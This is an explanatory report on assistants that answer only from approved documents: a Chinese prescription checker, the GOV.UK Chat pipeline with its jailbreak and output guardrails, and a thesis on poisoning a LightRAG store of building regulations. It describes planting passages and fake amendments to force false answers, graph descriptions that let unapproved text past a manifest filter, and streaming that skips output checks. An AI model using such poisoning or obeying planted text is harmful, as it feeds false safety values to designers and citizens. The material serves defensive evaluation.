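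A study in Singapore, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), offers a partial comparison. The researchers wrote 40 fictional cases containing 91 prescribing errors and tested five models on them, with and without retrieval by similarity search over drug monographs and hospital guidelines. Retrieval improved four of the models, but the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identified 51% of the errors without it and 49% with it. The researchers therefore gave pharmacists the version without retrieval. The pharmacists' average accuracy was 61% with the model's help and 46% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy on dosage errors fell from 52% to 43% when they used the model.

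In the Chinese study, pharmacists found 5 of the 11 dosage errors alone and all 11 with the checker. Including the correct dose range in the prompt may explain this result, but the two studies are too different to prove it. The Singapore cases had a median of 13 medication orders, while the Chinese prescriptions had a median of two drugs.

### What a narrow source leaves out

Official drug documents are a sensible choice for safety questions. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, checked whether different texts mentioned known uses and contraindications of 472 drugs. Wikipedia and research abstracts together mentioned 31% of the uses but only 17% of the contraindications. FDA-approved labels, the US counterpart of package inserts, mentioned 24% of the uses and 23% of the contraindications. These shares are low partly because the reference database often lists a specific form of a disease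 where a label mentions only the general condition.

However, selecting fields can lose a lot of this information. The contraindications section of the US labels listed only 2.6% of the contraindications, while the whole label listed 22.9%. Most of the others on the labels were in the warnings and the section on special populations. The Chinese checker has a field for special populations but no separate field for general warnings. Chinese inserts may arrange the information differently, so the US figures do not show how much the checker loses, but a hospital should compare the selected fields with the full inserts before relying on them.

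Rayeed and colleagues also found that the right document helps only if it contains the relevant fact. When a label named the contraindication, giving models a passage from the label instead of general prose raised their accuracy from 40% to 56%. When the label did not name it, accuracy fell by about five percentage points. A checker that finds no warning in an insert should therefore report only that it found none, not that the drug is safe.

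*Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information* (Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2026) reports a case where a restricted system missed a gap that a general model found. The researchers asked a RAG system to assess the statistical plan of a tuberculosis drug trial against E9, the FDA's guidance on statistics in clinical trials, and asked GPT-4o the same question without supplying any guidance. GPT-4o identified multiplicity in the secondary endpoints as a key deficiency, and the RAG system did not mention it.

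Multiplicity is the risk that a trial testing many outcomes will find an apparent effect by chance. With ten independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

GPT-4o drew on several European and American guidelines, while the RAG system relied on E9 alone. The narrow source may explain the omission, but E9 itself discusses multiplicity. The search may have failed to return that passage, or the model may not have used it, and the study design cannot show which explanation is correct. The comparison also covered only one protocol. On other points the RAG system was stricter. For example, it flagged that the plan did not explain how the researchers would recalculate the sample size, whereas GPT-4o rated seven items as compliant and only multiplicity as partly compliant.

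The RAG system's assessment scored 100% on an automatic measure of "faithfulness", meaning that the supplied documents supported its claims. It scored 65.9% on a second measure, which penalised omissions. A bank or hospital that tests only whether answers match their sources would not detect such omissions.

The same study shows that an approved document can also be wrong for the task. When Waikar and colleagues had the system check the label of Humira, an arthritis drug, it flagged the label for not mentioning children's assent to take part in research. That requirement applies to clinical trials, not labels, but the researchers had included guidance on trials among the reference documents. They manually checked the system's criticisms of two drug labels and got mixed results.

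The prescription checker's most serious gap is its lack of patient information. Liu and colleagues want to connect it to laboratory results, allergies and medication histories, which would put much more personal data in the prompt, even if none of it left the hospital. Exact matching could limit this if each drug's entry listed the patient data needed to check it. The program could then fetch a kidney test result only for drugs whose dose depends on kidney function.

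## GOV.UK Chat: answers drawn only from published guidance

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant, takes questions in everyday language, whereas the prescription checker finds its text by drug code. It answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and much else using only guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, built the first prototype in July 2023. GDS opened the assistant to users of the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users at about that time, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026).

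Everything in the assistant's document store is already public, so an attacker has much less to steal than in Copilot. The larger risk is that the assistant gives a wrong or offensive answer under the government's name.

### From question to answer

The design is unusually well documented. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes GDS, published a transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, in October 2025. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) is an account by GDS's data scientists, and the developers' manuals are also online. Suppose a new landlord asks whether they have to pay tax on the rent from a flat.

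1. Pattern rules look for phone numbers, email addresses, payment card numbers and similar data. If they find any, the application rejects the question and tells the landlord.
2. A separate LLM call judges whether the question is a jailbreak attempt and returns "pass" or "fail", as GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains.
3. An LLM classifies the request, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer, and picks one of several prepared ways to respond. If the question is ambiguous, the assistant can ask what the landlord means.
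4. The search finds the nearest chunks, using Amazon's Titan embedding model.
5. A reranking step also takes account of the type of document, using weights that GDS's content specialists helped to set. Current guidance can then outrank an old page with similar wording.
6. Claude, Anthropic's LLM, receives the chunks and writes the answer. Each chunk comes with a description of its page and the headings above it, so a sentence such as "the limit is £1,000" keeps its subject. If GOV.UK covers only part of the question, the assistant can give a partial answer.
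7. Another LLM call compares the answer with a numbered list of rules against things like personal data, political rhetoric and advice on illegal acts. If the answer breaks a rule, the landlord sees a message instead.
8. The landlord gets the answer with links to the pages behind it. GDS's *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025) explains that GDS kept its own method of splitting pages partly so that these links could lead to the relevant part of a page.

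The application also instructs the model to ignore its training data, but FINOS warns that no method reliably confines a model to the supplied text.

### Which pages the assistant can use

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. The 2025 transparency record estimates that about 100,000 of them are in the search index, split into roughly 700,000 chunks. At launch, GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) gave the figure as 80,000 pages of guidance.

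A program removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, along with material that doesn't suit a chatbot. It filters by metadata, such as document type, which is quick and consistent, but a person's name on an ordinary guidance page could stay in the index. The index also leaves out withdrawn pages and pages in other languages. The assistant can't search separate government sites, such as the Office for National Statistics site, or look inside services such as Universal Credit.

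ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes in *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that GOV.UK Chat uses the tax authority's general guidance but not its technical manuals. ICAEW therefore thinks the assistant may not suit complex tax questions.

Edits reach the index automatically. When a department publishes a change, the publishing system sends a message to the assistant's indexing program. According to GDS's *Message Queue consumption*, the program first checks that the index doesn't already hold a newer version of the page, because messages can arrive in the wrong order. If the department has withdrawn the page, the program deletes it from the index. Otherwise it splits the page into chunks at its headings, compares them with the old ones, and makes new vectors only for those that have changed.

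GDS chose this feed over a regular bulk copy of the site, which could be several days out of date, according to GDS's *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024). The feed avoids the drug maker's problem of quoting an old procedure until Sunday, but it also removes the pause in which staff could test a new index with questions before anyone used it. When a department publishes a page, it in effect approves that page for the assistant too.

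A less obvious failure in the feed occurs when the indexing program meets an error that its developers did not anticipate. The program discards the message and does not try again, because a developer will probably have to fix the code first. Until someone fixes it and resends the page, the assistant could presumably go on quoting the old text.

### Personal data that users type in

The pattern rules in the first step are crude. In the transparency record's example, any unbroken string of 16 digits counts as a card number, and the record does not mention the check-digit test that would remove most false alarms. Crude rules are reasonable here because a false alarm only makes the user retype the question.

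Personal data that the filter misses is a bigger problem. For example, "I earn £31,000 and my husband has cancer" matches none of the filter's patterns, and the consumer organisation Which? confirmed that users can include a salary. Under the terms of use in GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), people agree not to enter personal data, but the system processes whatever the filter misses. The output check should withhold an answer that repeats such data, but the question is already in the database by then.

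Clearing a conversation on a phone does not remove the copy on the servers, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice. That copy stays there for 12 months. The model runs inside cloud accounts that GDS controls, so Anthropic does not receive the questions. Users can also opt out of having GDS analyse their data. GDS's *Deleting opted-out end user data in BigQuery* describes how a member of staff then starts the deletion by hand, an approach that works while few people opt out.

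### Two pilots and a 90% score

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. GDS credits its data scientists and better models. It also changed supplier from OpenAI to Anthropic during this period, so the two figures can't show how much any one improvement contributed.

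Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers together. GDS says an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. An answer that covers three parts of a four-part question can therefore fail even if every sentence in it is true, and GDS says inaccurate answers are often incomplete in this way.

The automated tools include an LLM that compares answers with an "ideal answer" and measures factual precision and factual recall. Precision is normally the share of facts in the answer that are correct, and recall is the share of facts in the ideal answer that the answer includes. If the ideal answer for the landlord has five facts and the assistant gives three of them and no others, its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%. The answer could also score perfectly on groundedness, which, like the faithfulness score in the tuberculosis trial study,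 does not penalise omissions.

GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot. If the 90% comes from that review, its sampling margin of error is less than two percentage points either way. The assessors' strictness and the choice of questions probably affected the figure more than sampling error did. The satisfaction figures are much less certain. GDS reports that 73% of app users surveyed found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, which matches 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses it lists for that pilot.

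The assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to questions it answers, then of 100 questions within its scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. For a tax question, no answer is usually better than a wrong one, so a higher answer rate would not necessarily be an improvement.

### Wrong answers from the right source

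Restricting the source seems to help. GDS says GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. The Open Data Institute put more than 22,000 artificial "citizen queries" to general models and compared the responses with GOV.UK. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced the incorrect answer that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. But independent testers have also found serious mistakes in GOV.UK Chat.

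The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which writes guidance for people who can't afford a tax adviser, tried common tax questions on GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the assistant did well on a question about £5,000 of bank interest. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it replied that no capital gains tax would arise. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. An outsider cannot tell whether the search missed the relevant page or the model misread it. GDS could probably find out, since it keeps the details of each model response.

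Another mistake arose because the question left out relevant information. LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay their heating payment, and the assistant answered "No". Repayment depends on whether total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so a pensioner who also has £3,000 of rental income could have to repay. The answer went on to suggest checking total income, but a hurried reader might stop at the first word. GDS introduced clarifying questions for ambiguous requests, and one about other income would have been useful here.

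Which? asked about tax on rental income. The assistant correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the deadline for registering. It did not explain that a landlord must choose between claiming the allowance and deducting actual expenses, or that mortgage interest is not an ordinary deductible expense. It also left out the new digital reporting rules for landlords with income above £50,000. But when Which? asked about those rules directly, the assistant explained them in detail. The guidance was evidently in the store, so either the search had missed it or the model had left it out of the earlier answer.

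Old messages in a conversation can cause errors too. The assistant uses them to interpret each new question, and GDS's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that clearing them before a new topic will make answers more accurate. Otherwise, someone who has been asking about a limited company and then asks when their tax is due might get the company's deadline.

LITRG's tests, on a much smaller sample, suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%. Both results could be right. If a quarter of the questions were about tax and the assistant got 75% of them right, 95% accuracy on the rest would give 90% overall. Tax is one of the subjects people ask about most.

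Which? explains that someone who relies on a wrong answer from the assistant still owes the tax and may face a penalty. The tax authority can be bound by its own incorrect advice in narrow circumstances, but the assistant's repeated warnings would make it hard to argue that relying on its answer was reasonable. The warnings may have less effect on what people do. In GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

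GDS has since shortened the introduction to three screens, one of which tells users to check answers against the sources. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) describes these screens but gives no new accuracy figure. In the weeks after the soft launch, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. GDS then reported in May only that performance matched the recent pilot.

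### No successes in 508 attempts

GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts during the two pilots and says its safeguards stopped every one. A minister told the House of Lords the same about the October 2025 pilot, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither account identifies who made the attempts, but it was probably pilot users, since GDS describes its work with specialist testers separately.

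Those specialists had more success, at least early on. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) acknowledges that jailbreaks occurred in internal testing. According to GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), GDS added the output check because testers acting as attackers also exposed problems that staff didn't believe they could solve by rewording the prompt. By October 2025, tests by the government's AI Security Institute and a separate IT security check had found the assistant resilient overall, but the testers would not guarantee that every attempt would fail.

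A count of zero does put a limit on the failure rate, under some assumptions. Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability that all 508 fail is

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁸

If p were 1%, this would be only 0.6%, so a rate that high is very unlikely. The 95% limit is the value of p at which the result is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/508) ≈ 0.59%

The true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the upper end. At 0.59%, about 59 of every 10,000 attempts would succeed, and a person who tried 100 times would have a 45% chance of getting through at least once.

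Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. If 50 people made all 508 attempts, each repeating one trick, the evidence would be closer to 50 attempts than 508, and the limit would rise to about 6%. The pilots also used different versions of the assistant, so not all 508 attempts tested the version that GDS later launched.

How GDS identified the attempts matters even more, but it has not explained this. If 508 is the number of questions that the jailbreak check rejected, it leaves out any attacks the check missed, which are the ones most likely to have succeeded. It would also include false alarms. A 1% false-positive rate on about 26,000 harmless questions would produce about 260 of them, half the total. It would be sounder to have people read a random sample of all the conversations and look for jailbreaks that no filter had flagged.

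The pilot's few hundred casual attempts are weak evidence of what an expert could do in an afternoon, because attackers learn as they go and most pilot users had little reason to persist. Computer Weekly reports that the AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. GDS tries to slow attackers down by publishing the assistant's code without the prompts. Its *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that GDS's own tests showed the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. An attacker can still learn about the hidden rules by watching which questions the assistant refuses.

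For now, a successful jailbreak would mostly embarrass the government. The stakes will rise if GDS goes ahead with its longer-term plans, which include passing users to advisers in the same chat and using agents to complete tasks for them.

### Checking an answer before anyone reads it

The assistant takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer. GDS attributes the delay mainly to its choice of accurate but slower models, and the output check adds to it.

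In 2024, GDS considered using a separate LLM call for each output rule, which would have made it clearer why an answer failed but would have cost more and taken longer. It instead put all the rules into one prompt, accepting that the prompt's complexity might make the check less reliable. It also noted that false positives would make the assistant less useful. Which? encountered the check when it asked how to reduce inheritance tax. After two refusals, a third attempt produced a message that the answer did not meet the content guidelines, possibly because it was unclear or amounted to professional advice. Which? got no information about inheritance tax, though the check may have worked as intended.

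In the app pilot, GDS tried four answer speeds and three ways of displaying answers with 144 people. Participants were more satisfied with faster answers and liked streaming. GDS is considering streaming, but says it would have to redesign some of its safeguards first.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the 10.7 seconds consist of 2.7 for input checks and search, 6 for writing the answer and 2 for checking it. With streaming and no output check, the first words could appear after 2.7 seconds. If the application instead checked each of three paragraphs before showing it, and each took 2 seconds to write and 1 to check, the first paragraph would appear after 5.7 seconds. That would roughly halve the wait for the first text but require three checks instead of one.

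It would also make the checks harder. In LITRG's heating payment example, the first paragraph might contain only the "No", with the warning about other income in the second. A filter that checked only the first paragraph would either block an answer that the second paragraph would make acceptable or let a misleading one through. The application could instruct the model to put conditions first, which would also help hurried readers.

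Developers can also switch on streaming without noticing that it bypasses a check. TYPO3's *Guardrail enforcement gaps*, a design record for an open-source web publishing system, describes a filter that never ran on streamed answers, so they went out unscreened and unaudited.

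## A register of approved documents under attack: UK building regulations

GOV.UK Chat takes in a page when a government department publishes it, but an architects' practice that wants an assistant for building regulations has to choose its own files. In England, the official guidance is a series of Approved Documents on subjects such as fire safety and ventilation. Much of it is exact values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. A wrong width looks as plausible as the right one, so the practice needs to know where every value came from. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, November 2026), a master's thesis, tested whether a register of approved files could protect such an assistant against planted documents.

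### From official approval to an answer

The Secretary of State approves each Approved Document under section 6 of the Building Act 1984. The notice of approval in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Approved Document B, Volume 1 & Volume 2* (2025) lists the fire safety documents it approves, the legal requirements they cover and the date the approval takes effect.

This makes the text official, but somebody at the practice still has to accept the file into the assistant's store. That person downloads the file, checks it against the notice and enters it in the manifest. The entry might look like this:

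| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Document | Approved Document B, volume 2, 2019 edition with later amendments |
| Official approval | Notice of 2 March 2025, Circular 01/2025 |
| Takes effect | 2 March 2025 |
| Hash | A 64-character fingerprint of the file |
| Replaces | The uncorrected file with the same title |
| Status | Replaced by a later version, but kept for older projects |
| Accepted by | A named employee, with the date |

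A loading program recomputes the document's hash and stops if it differs from the one in the manifest. Otherwise, it splits the document into chunks, labels each with the document's version and effective date, and indexes them.

When the ministry publishes a new version, staff add an entry, index the new file and mark the old entry as replaced. They keep the old file and index so that they can roll back to the previous version if something goes wrong, for example if a table in the new file loses its column headings during loading. Drug makers need a similar procedure for changes to their computerised systems.

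The application can then end each answer with the edition, paragraph and effective date. It should copy these from the chunk labels instead of having the model write them, because a model can invent a reference or, as in EchoLeak, follow an instruction to leave one out.

### What a hash can detect

Changing a single character in a file changes its hash completely. If someone edited a stair width from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm in the practice's copy of a document, the loading program would reject the file.

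A hash also distinguishes files with the same title. In March 2025 the ministry replaced both volumes of Approved Document B with corrected files under the same titles. *Amendments to Approved Document B (fire safety)* (2025), a letter by the ministry's John Palmer, lists the corrections, which include an end date for a note about external walls. An employee who compared only the titles could not tell which file the practice had loaded.

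However, a hash cannot detect a mistake that was already in the file when somebody approved it. The ministry published a new edition of Approved Document L, on energy use, on 24 March 2026. One of its tables listed a type of wall between flats as "No heat loss" for energy calculations. In *Amendments to Approved Documents L (Energy and greenhouse gas emissions) and F* (2026), dated 8 September, the ministry's Keeran Jugdoyal changed the entry to "Heat loss". For more than five months, the file with the mistake would have passed every hash check, and an assistant could have quoted the wrong entry with an accurate reference to an official document.

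The edition does not take effect until March 2027, so this mistake may have done little harm. But such corrections are fairly common. *Amendments to Approved Document T (toilets)* corrected another document in November 2025. So someone at the practice has to watch the government's list of *Building regulations divisional circular letters* and replace files when corrections appear.

The manifest also needs protection, because an attacker who can edit both a file and its entry can record the new hash. Yingyan He recommends a signed manifest. The digital signature lets the loading program detect changes by anyone who does not hold the signing key.

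### Editions that apply side by side

The newest version is not always the one that applies. In *Approved Document B (Fire Safety)* (2024), Palmer announced three sets of amendments at once, to take effect in March 2025, September 2026 and September 2029. The ministry also publishes volumes that combine the current text with future amendments. A single file can therefore contain both the current rule and its 2029 replacement, so each chunk needs its own effective date.

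Older text can also remain valid for some projects. Since 2 March 2025, the guidance has called for sprinklers in all new care homes. Suppose two developers applied for approval of care homes in January 2025, and one began pouring foundations in June and the other in October. The transitional rules allowed six months from 2 March for work to start, so the previous edition still applies to the first home but not to the second. If the practice has deleted that edition, its assistant will give the first developer the wrong guidance. If it has kept both, the assistant needs the application date and the date work began to select the right one.

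Other official files should stay out of the store. The GOV.UK page *Fire safety* still offers a set of March 2024 amendments that the ministry replaced before they took effect, marked "No longer current". A government consultation site hosts HM Government's *Fire Safety Approved Document B* (2026), which has the usual title page but contains proposed changes. A program that accepted everything from government websites would load both.

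The person who approves a file therefore needs to understand the regulations. The thesis recommends treating the right to add documents as a privileged role and logging every addition. It would also be sensible for one employee to propose a file and another to accept it, with a deputy for each so that absences do not delay urgent amendments.

### PoisonedRAG and planted documents

Poisoning means planting false documents in a store so that the assistant gives the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker needs only a way to add text, not access to the model. This could be a public page that anyone can edit, a website the application collects documents from, or an employee's right to upload files.

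*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this attack on RAG. The models it tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, but later researchers still use its method for comparison. A planted text must be similar enough to the question for the search to return it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's false answer. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a store of about 2.7 million and got the false answer 97% of the time on one set of questions. The size of the store gave little protection because the application used only the top five search results, and nearly all of them were planted.

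The search returned the planted texts for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attack did not target. A practice that ran a fixed set of test questions after each update would therefore probably miss the attack unless the set included the targeted question.

The defences that Zou and colleagues tried did not work well. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. A test for unnatural language could not separate planted texts from genuine ones, probably because an LLM had written most of the planted text. Removing duplicate texts by their hashes had no effect, because every planted text was different. A manifest uses hashes differently, to check whether somebody approved a file.

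*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the search returns more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. Zou and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one set of questions when the application used 50 search results, at most five of them planted. Both findings could be right if few of the other texts contained the correct answer.

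### An attack on 150 building questions

Yingyan He tested poisoning on LightRAG, an open-source program that searches both ordinary chunks and a knowledge graph. An LLM builds the graph during indexing by identifying things such as "escape stair", linking them to related things, and writing a short description of each thing and link. If several documents mention the same thing, LightRAG merges the descriptions. The prompt includes both chunks and descriptions.

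The index contained two official volumes, split into 850 chunks. Each of the 150 test questions had a known answer in the documents, and 93 questions concerned life safety. Yingyan He pre-registered the study by fixing the hypotheses, tests and thresholds before the first attack, which makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards. Each question ran three times. An attack counted as successful if at least two of the three answers contained the false value, omitted the correct one and were not refusals.

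With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%. This understates the damage, because about six in ten answers to the attacked questions omitted the correct value. Even a single planted passage reached the prompt every time. Planting five passages instead of one raised the share of cited references that were planted from about 22% to 42%, and the share of answers with only the false value from about 13% to 24%.

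A second attack used passages designed to create misleading links in the graph. It succeeded on 22 questions, although the registered prediction was that it would do better than the first.

The model's confidence gave readers little warning of wrong answers. In a later test, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 91% of the answers it rated 5 were correct. With planted passages in the index, that share fell to 62%, and the model still rated three quarters of its answers 5.

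### Three defences in eight combinations

The thesis tested three defences:

- The manifest filter gives a chunk a higher score if its file is in the manifest and has the right hash, and a lower score if it cannot be traced to the manifest. It also lowers the score of chunks that look unusual. Only the top 20 chunks enter the prompt.
- The graph check compares numbers in the graph with a table of 145 official values and removes links that contradict them.
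- The answer check uses a small language model to compare each sentence of the answer with its cited evidence. If the evidence does not support a sentence, the application tells the user to consult the original document instead.

These three can be switched on or off independently, which gives eight combinations. Each combination was tested against the graph attack, with 72 attacked questions and 78 clean ones. The table counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

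| Defences in use | Attack success rate | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions answered correctly | Clean questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Manifest filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Manifest filter and graph check | 2% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Manifest filter and answer check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
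| Graph check and answer check | 5% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | 23% |

With the manifest filter alone, the assistant answered 86 out of 100 attacked questions correctly and refused none. With all three defences, it answered 17 correctly and refused 80. Using all three still gives a slightly better attack success rate, but that measure counts a refusal as a failed attack, so an assistant that refused every question would have a perfect rate.

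The registered threshold did not show this difference either. It required the attack success rate to fall to about 8% or less, and six of the seven combinations with at least one defence met it. Four of those six met it by refusing 69% to 80% of the attacked questions, and their accuracy on clean questions fell by 58 to 74 percentage points. A buyer therefore needs to know the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean questions as well as the attack success rate.

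The answer check may have done so badly because LightRAG cites whole files, which meant the checking model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. In the main tests, the check never found a contradiction and refused answers only because it could not confirm a sentence. A version that compared each sentence with the exact passage it was based on might refuse far less often.

The graph check had almost no effect. Its table covered only about half the questions. The attack also used false claims about when a rule applied, which cannot be checked against a table of numbers.

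### What the manifest filter cost

In a separate test on the clean index, the manifest filter had an estimated effect of zero on accuracy. The statistical test ruled out a loss of more than 4.64 percentage points, just inside the registered limit of five. A variant of the filter reduced accuracy by 32 points.

The two versions treated the manifest the same way. Both identified unusual chunks by comparing the results of several searches, but the variant used a different graph search. The manifest could not have caused the loss, because every chunk in the clean index came from a registered file and got the same bonus. A practice might therefore do better with a plain manifest check and no score for unusual text.

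All these results come from one version of LightRAG, one commercial model and a small index of English documents. The same person wrote the questions, designed the defences and analysed the results. Scores from another company's LLM matched on 50 of 58 explanatory answers, which gives some support to the scoring but not to the choice of questions. The defences were not tested against the first attack, which succeeded on 33 questions, so their effect on it is unknown. The gap between answering and refusing is still large enough to take seriously, and it appeared again in two later rounds of tests with corrected software.

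### How unregistered text reached the prompt

A manifest filter should also block genuine documents that nobody has registered. To measure this effect, Yingyan He added a real 2026 amendment to the index and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. Without the amendment, the assistant answered three correctly. With the amendment in both the index and the manifest, it answered 16. With the amendment in the index but not in the manifest, it answered 17, although the filter should have kept the score close to three.

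The filter had kept the amendment's chunks out of the prompt, but it did not inspect the descriptions in the knowledge graph. For 16 of the questions, the amendment had wording distinctive enough to trace. That wording appeared in the descriptions for 14 of those questions and never in the chunks.

Planted text got past the manifest filter in the same way. A few attacks still succeeded with the filter on, even though the answers cited no planted chunk. The thesis examined the full prompt in two cases, and the false claim was in the graph descriptions every time.

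Filtering the descriptions after indexing would be difficult. Suppose an official document gives a stair width of 1,000 mm and a planted one gives 900 mm. LightRAG may merge both into one description of "escape stair", with no record of which document supplied which value. The loading program therefore has to check the manifest before indexing, so the LLM building the graph never reads an unapproved file. For the same reason, a practice that removes a withdrawn document's chunks also has to regenerate every description that drew on the document, or rebuild the graph from the files still in the manifest.

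An effective check before indexing would reduce the assistant's correct answers from 16 or 17 of the 20 questions to about three until somebody registered the amendment. Accuracy stayed high in this test only because the filter did not work as intended. The practice would have to register amendments quickly, ideally before they took effect.

### Labels, limits and suspicious changes

Some systems leave doubtful text in the prompt but tell the model where it came from. The thesis cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which credibility labels reduced the success rate of a graph attack from 89.2% to 45.7%. That is a large improvement, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded, so labels are a poor substitute for keeping unapproved files out.

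Another approach limits how much of the prompt each source can fill. Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues (2026), in *W-RAG*, describe a system for drafting company documents from several collections, such as regulations, scientific papers and news. It ranks chunks within each collection and gives each collection a share of the prompt:

tokens from a collection = its weight × total tokens

With a limit of 4,000 tokens and a weight of 40% for regulations, 1,600 tokens would come from the regulations no matter how many news articles matched the question. Each chunk also carries the name of its collection. Dhulipala and colleagues designed this system to produce more complete documents and did not present it as a defence against poisoning. It might still help, since planted news articles could not crowd out the regulations, but it would not help if the attacker got a file into the regulations collection.

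A filter can also look for documents that change the answer. The thesis describes RAGuard, which removes each retrieved document in turn and flags any whose removal alters the result. This makes sense for stable facts, but a genuine amendment to building regulations is supposed to change the answer, so such a filter might flag the documents that users most need.

### Answers that name the right version

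Fake amendments are especially dangerous because real amendments do change the rules. Yingyan He planted three invented notices, each claiming that a 2026 amendment had changed a value. All 18 answers repeated the false value and presented the amendment as current. One answer correctly gave the stair width in the 2019 edition as 800 mm, then added that the amendment had increased it to 900 mm. The automatic scoring marked many of these answers as correct because they contained the original value, but a designer who read one would use the false value.

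A test of a regulations assistant therefore has to check which document and date the answer relies on, as well as the number. The application can do part of this itself by checking every amendment mentioned in an answer against the manifest, and it should give a warning if one is not listed.

The assistant also made mistakes with genuine amendments. On 12 September 2026, the thesis tested two larger indexes containing fire safety amendments that would not take effect until 30 September. With each index, one of five relevant answers presented a future rule for residential blocks of 18 metres or more as current. With the largest index, that answer cited the official amendment but left out its start date. Two of the five questions, including the one about residential blocks, also tested whether the assistant attributed the rule to the document that governs it, and it failed both with each index.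 These samples are tiny, but the mistakes are plausible because the chunks had no edition or date labels.

*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that such labels help. Its test set has 547 questions about 355 dated versions of five UK Acts of Parliament. Four LLMs answered 21% to 26% of the questions correctly with ordinary vector search, and 68% to 75% with a system that tracks versions.

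The system first works out which document and version the question is about, then searches only the chunks labelled with that document and version. It also compares consecutive versions in advance and stores the differences. This helps with questions about when a rule changed, because a requirement that first appears in one edition may not be marked there as new.

Most of the improvement came from filtering by document and version labels. On 869 questions about software manuals, one LLM answered 41% correctly with ordinary search, 86% with that filter alone, and 94% with the full system. A practice that already records versions in its manifest could build the filter without a knowledge graph.

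Keeping old versions matters too. When Stuhlmann and colleagues removed about three quarters of the software versions, the share of answers that identified the exact version in which a feature had changed fell from 82% to 20%. But 85% of answers still placed the change in the right interval between the remaining versions. A practice that had skipped some amendments could likewise find out roughly when a rule changed, but not which amendment changed it.

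Stuhlmann and colleagues had an LLM write the questions, and no lawyers reviewed the legal ones. They also assume each version simply follows the one before, and leave in-force dates to future work. A filter that always picked the latest version would choose the wrong edition for one of the two care homes. The application would have to use each project's dates to choose the edition before it searched.
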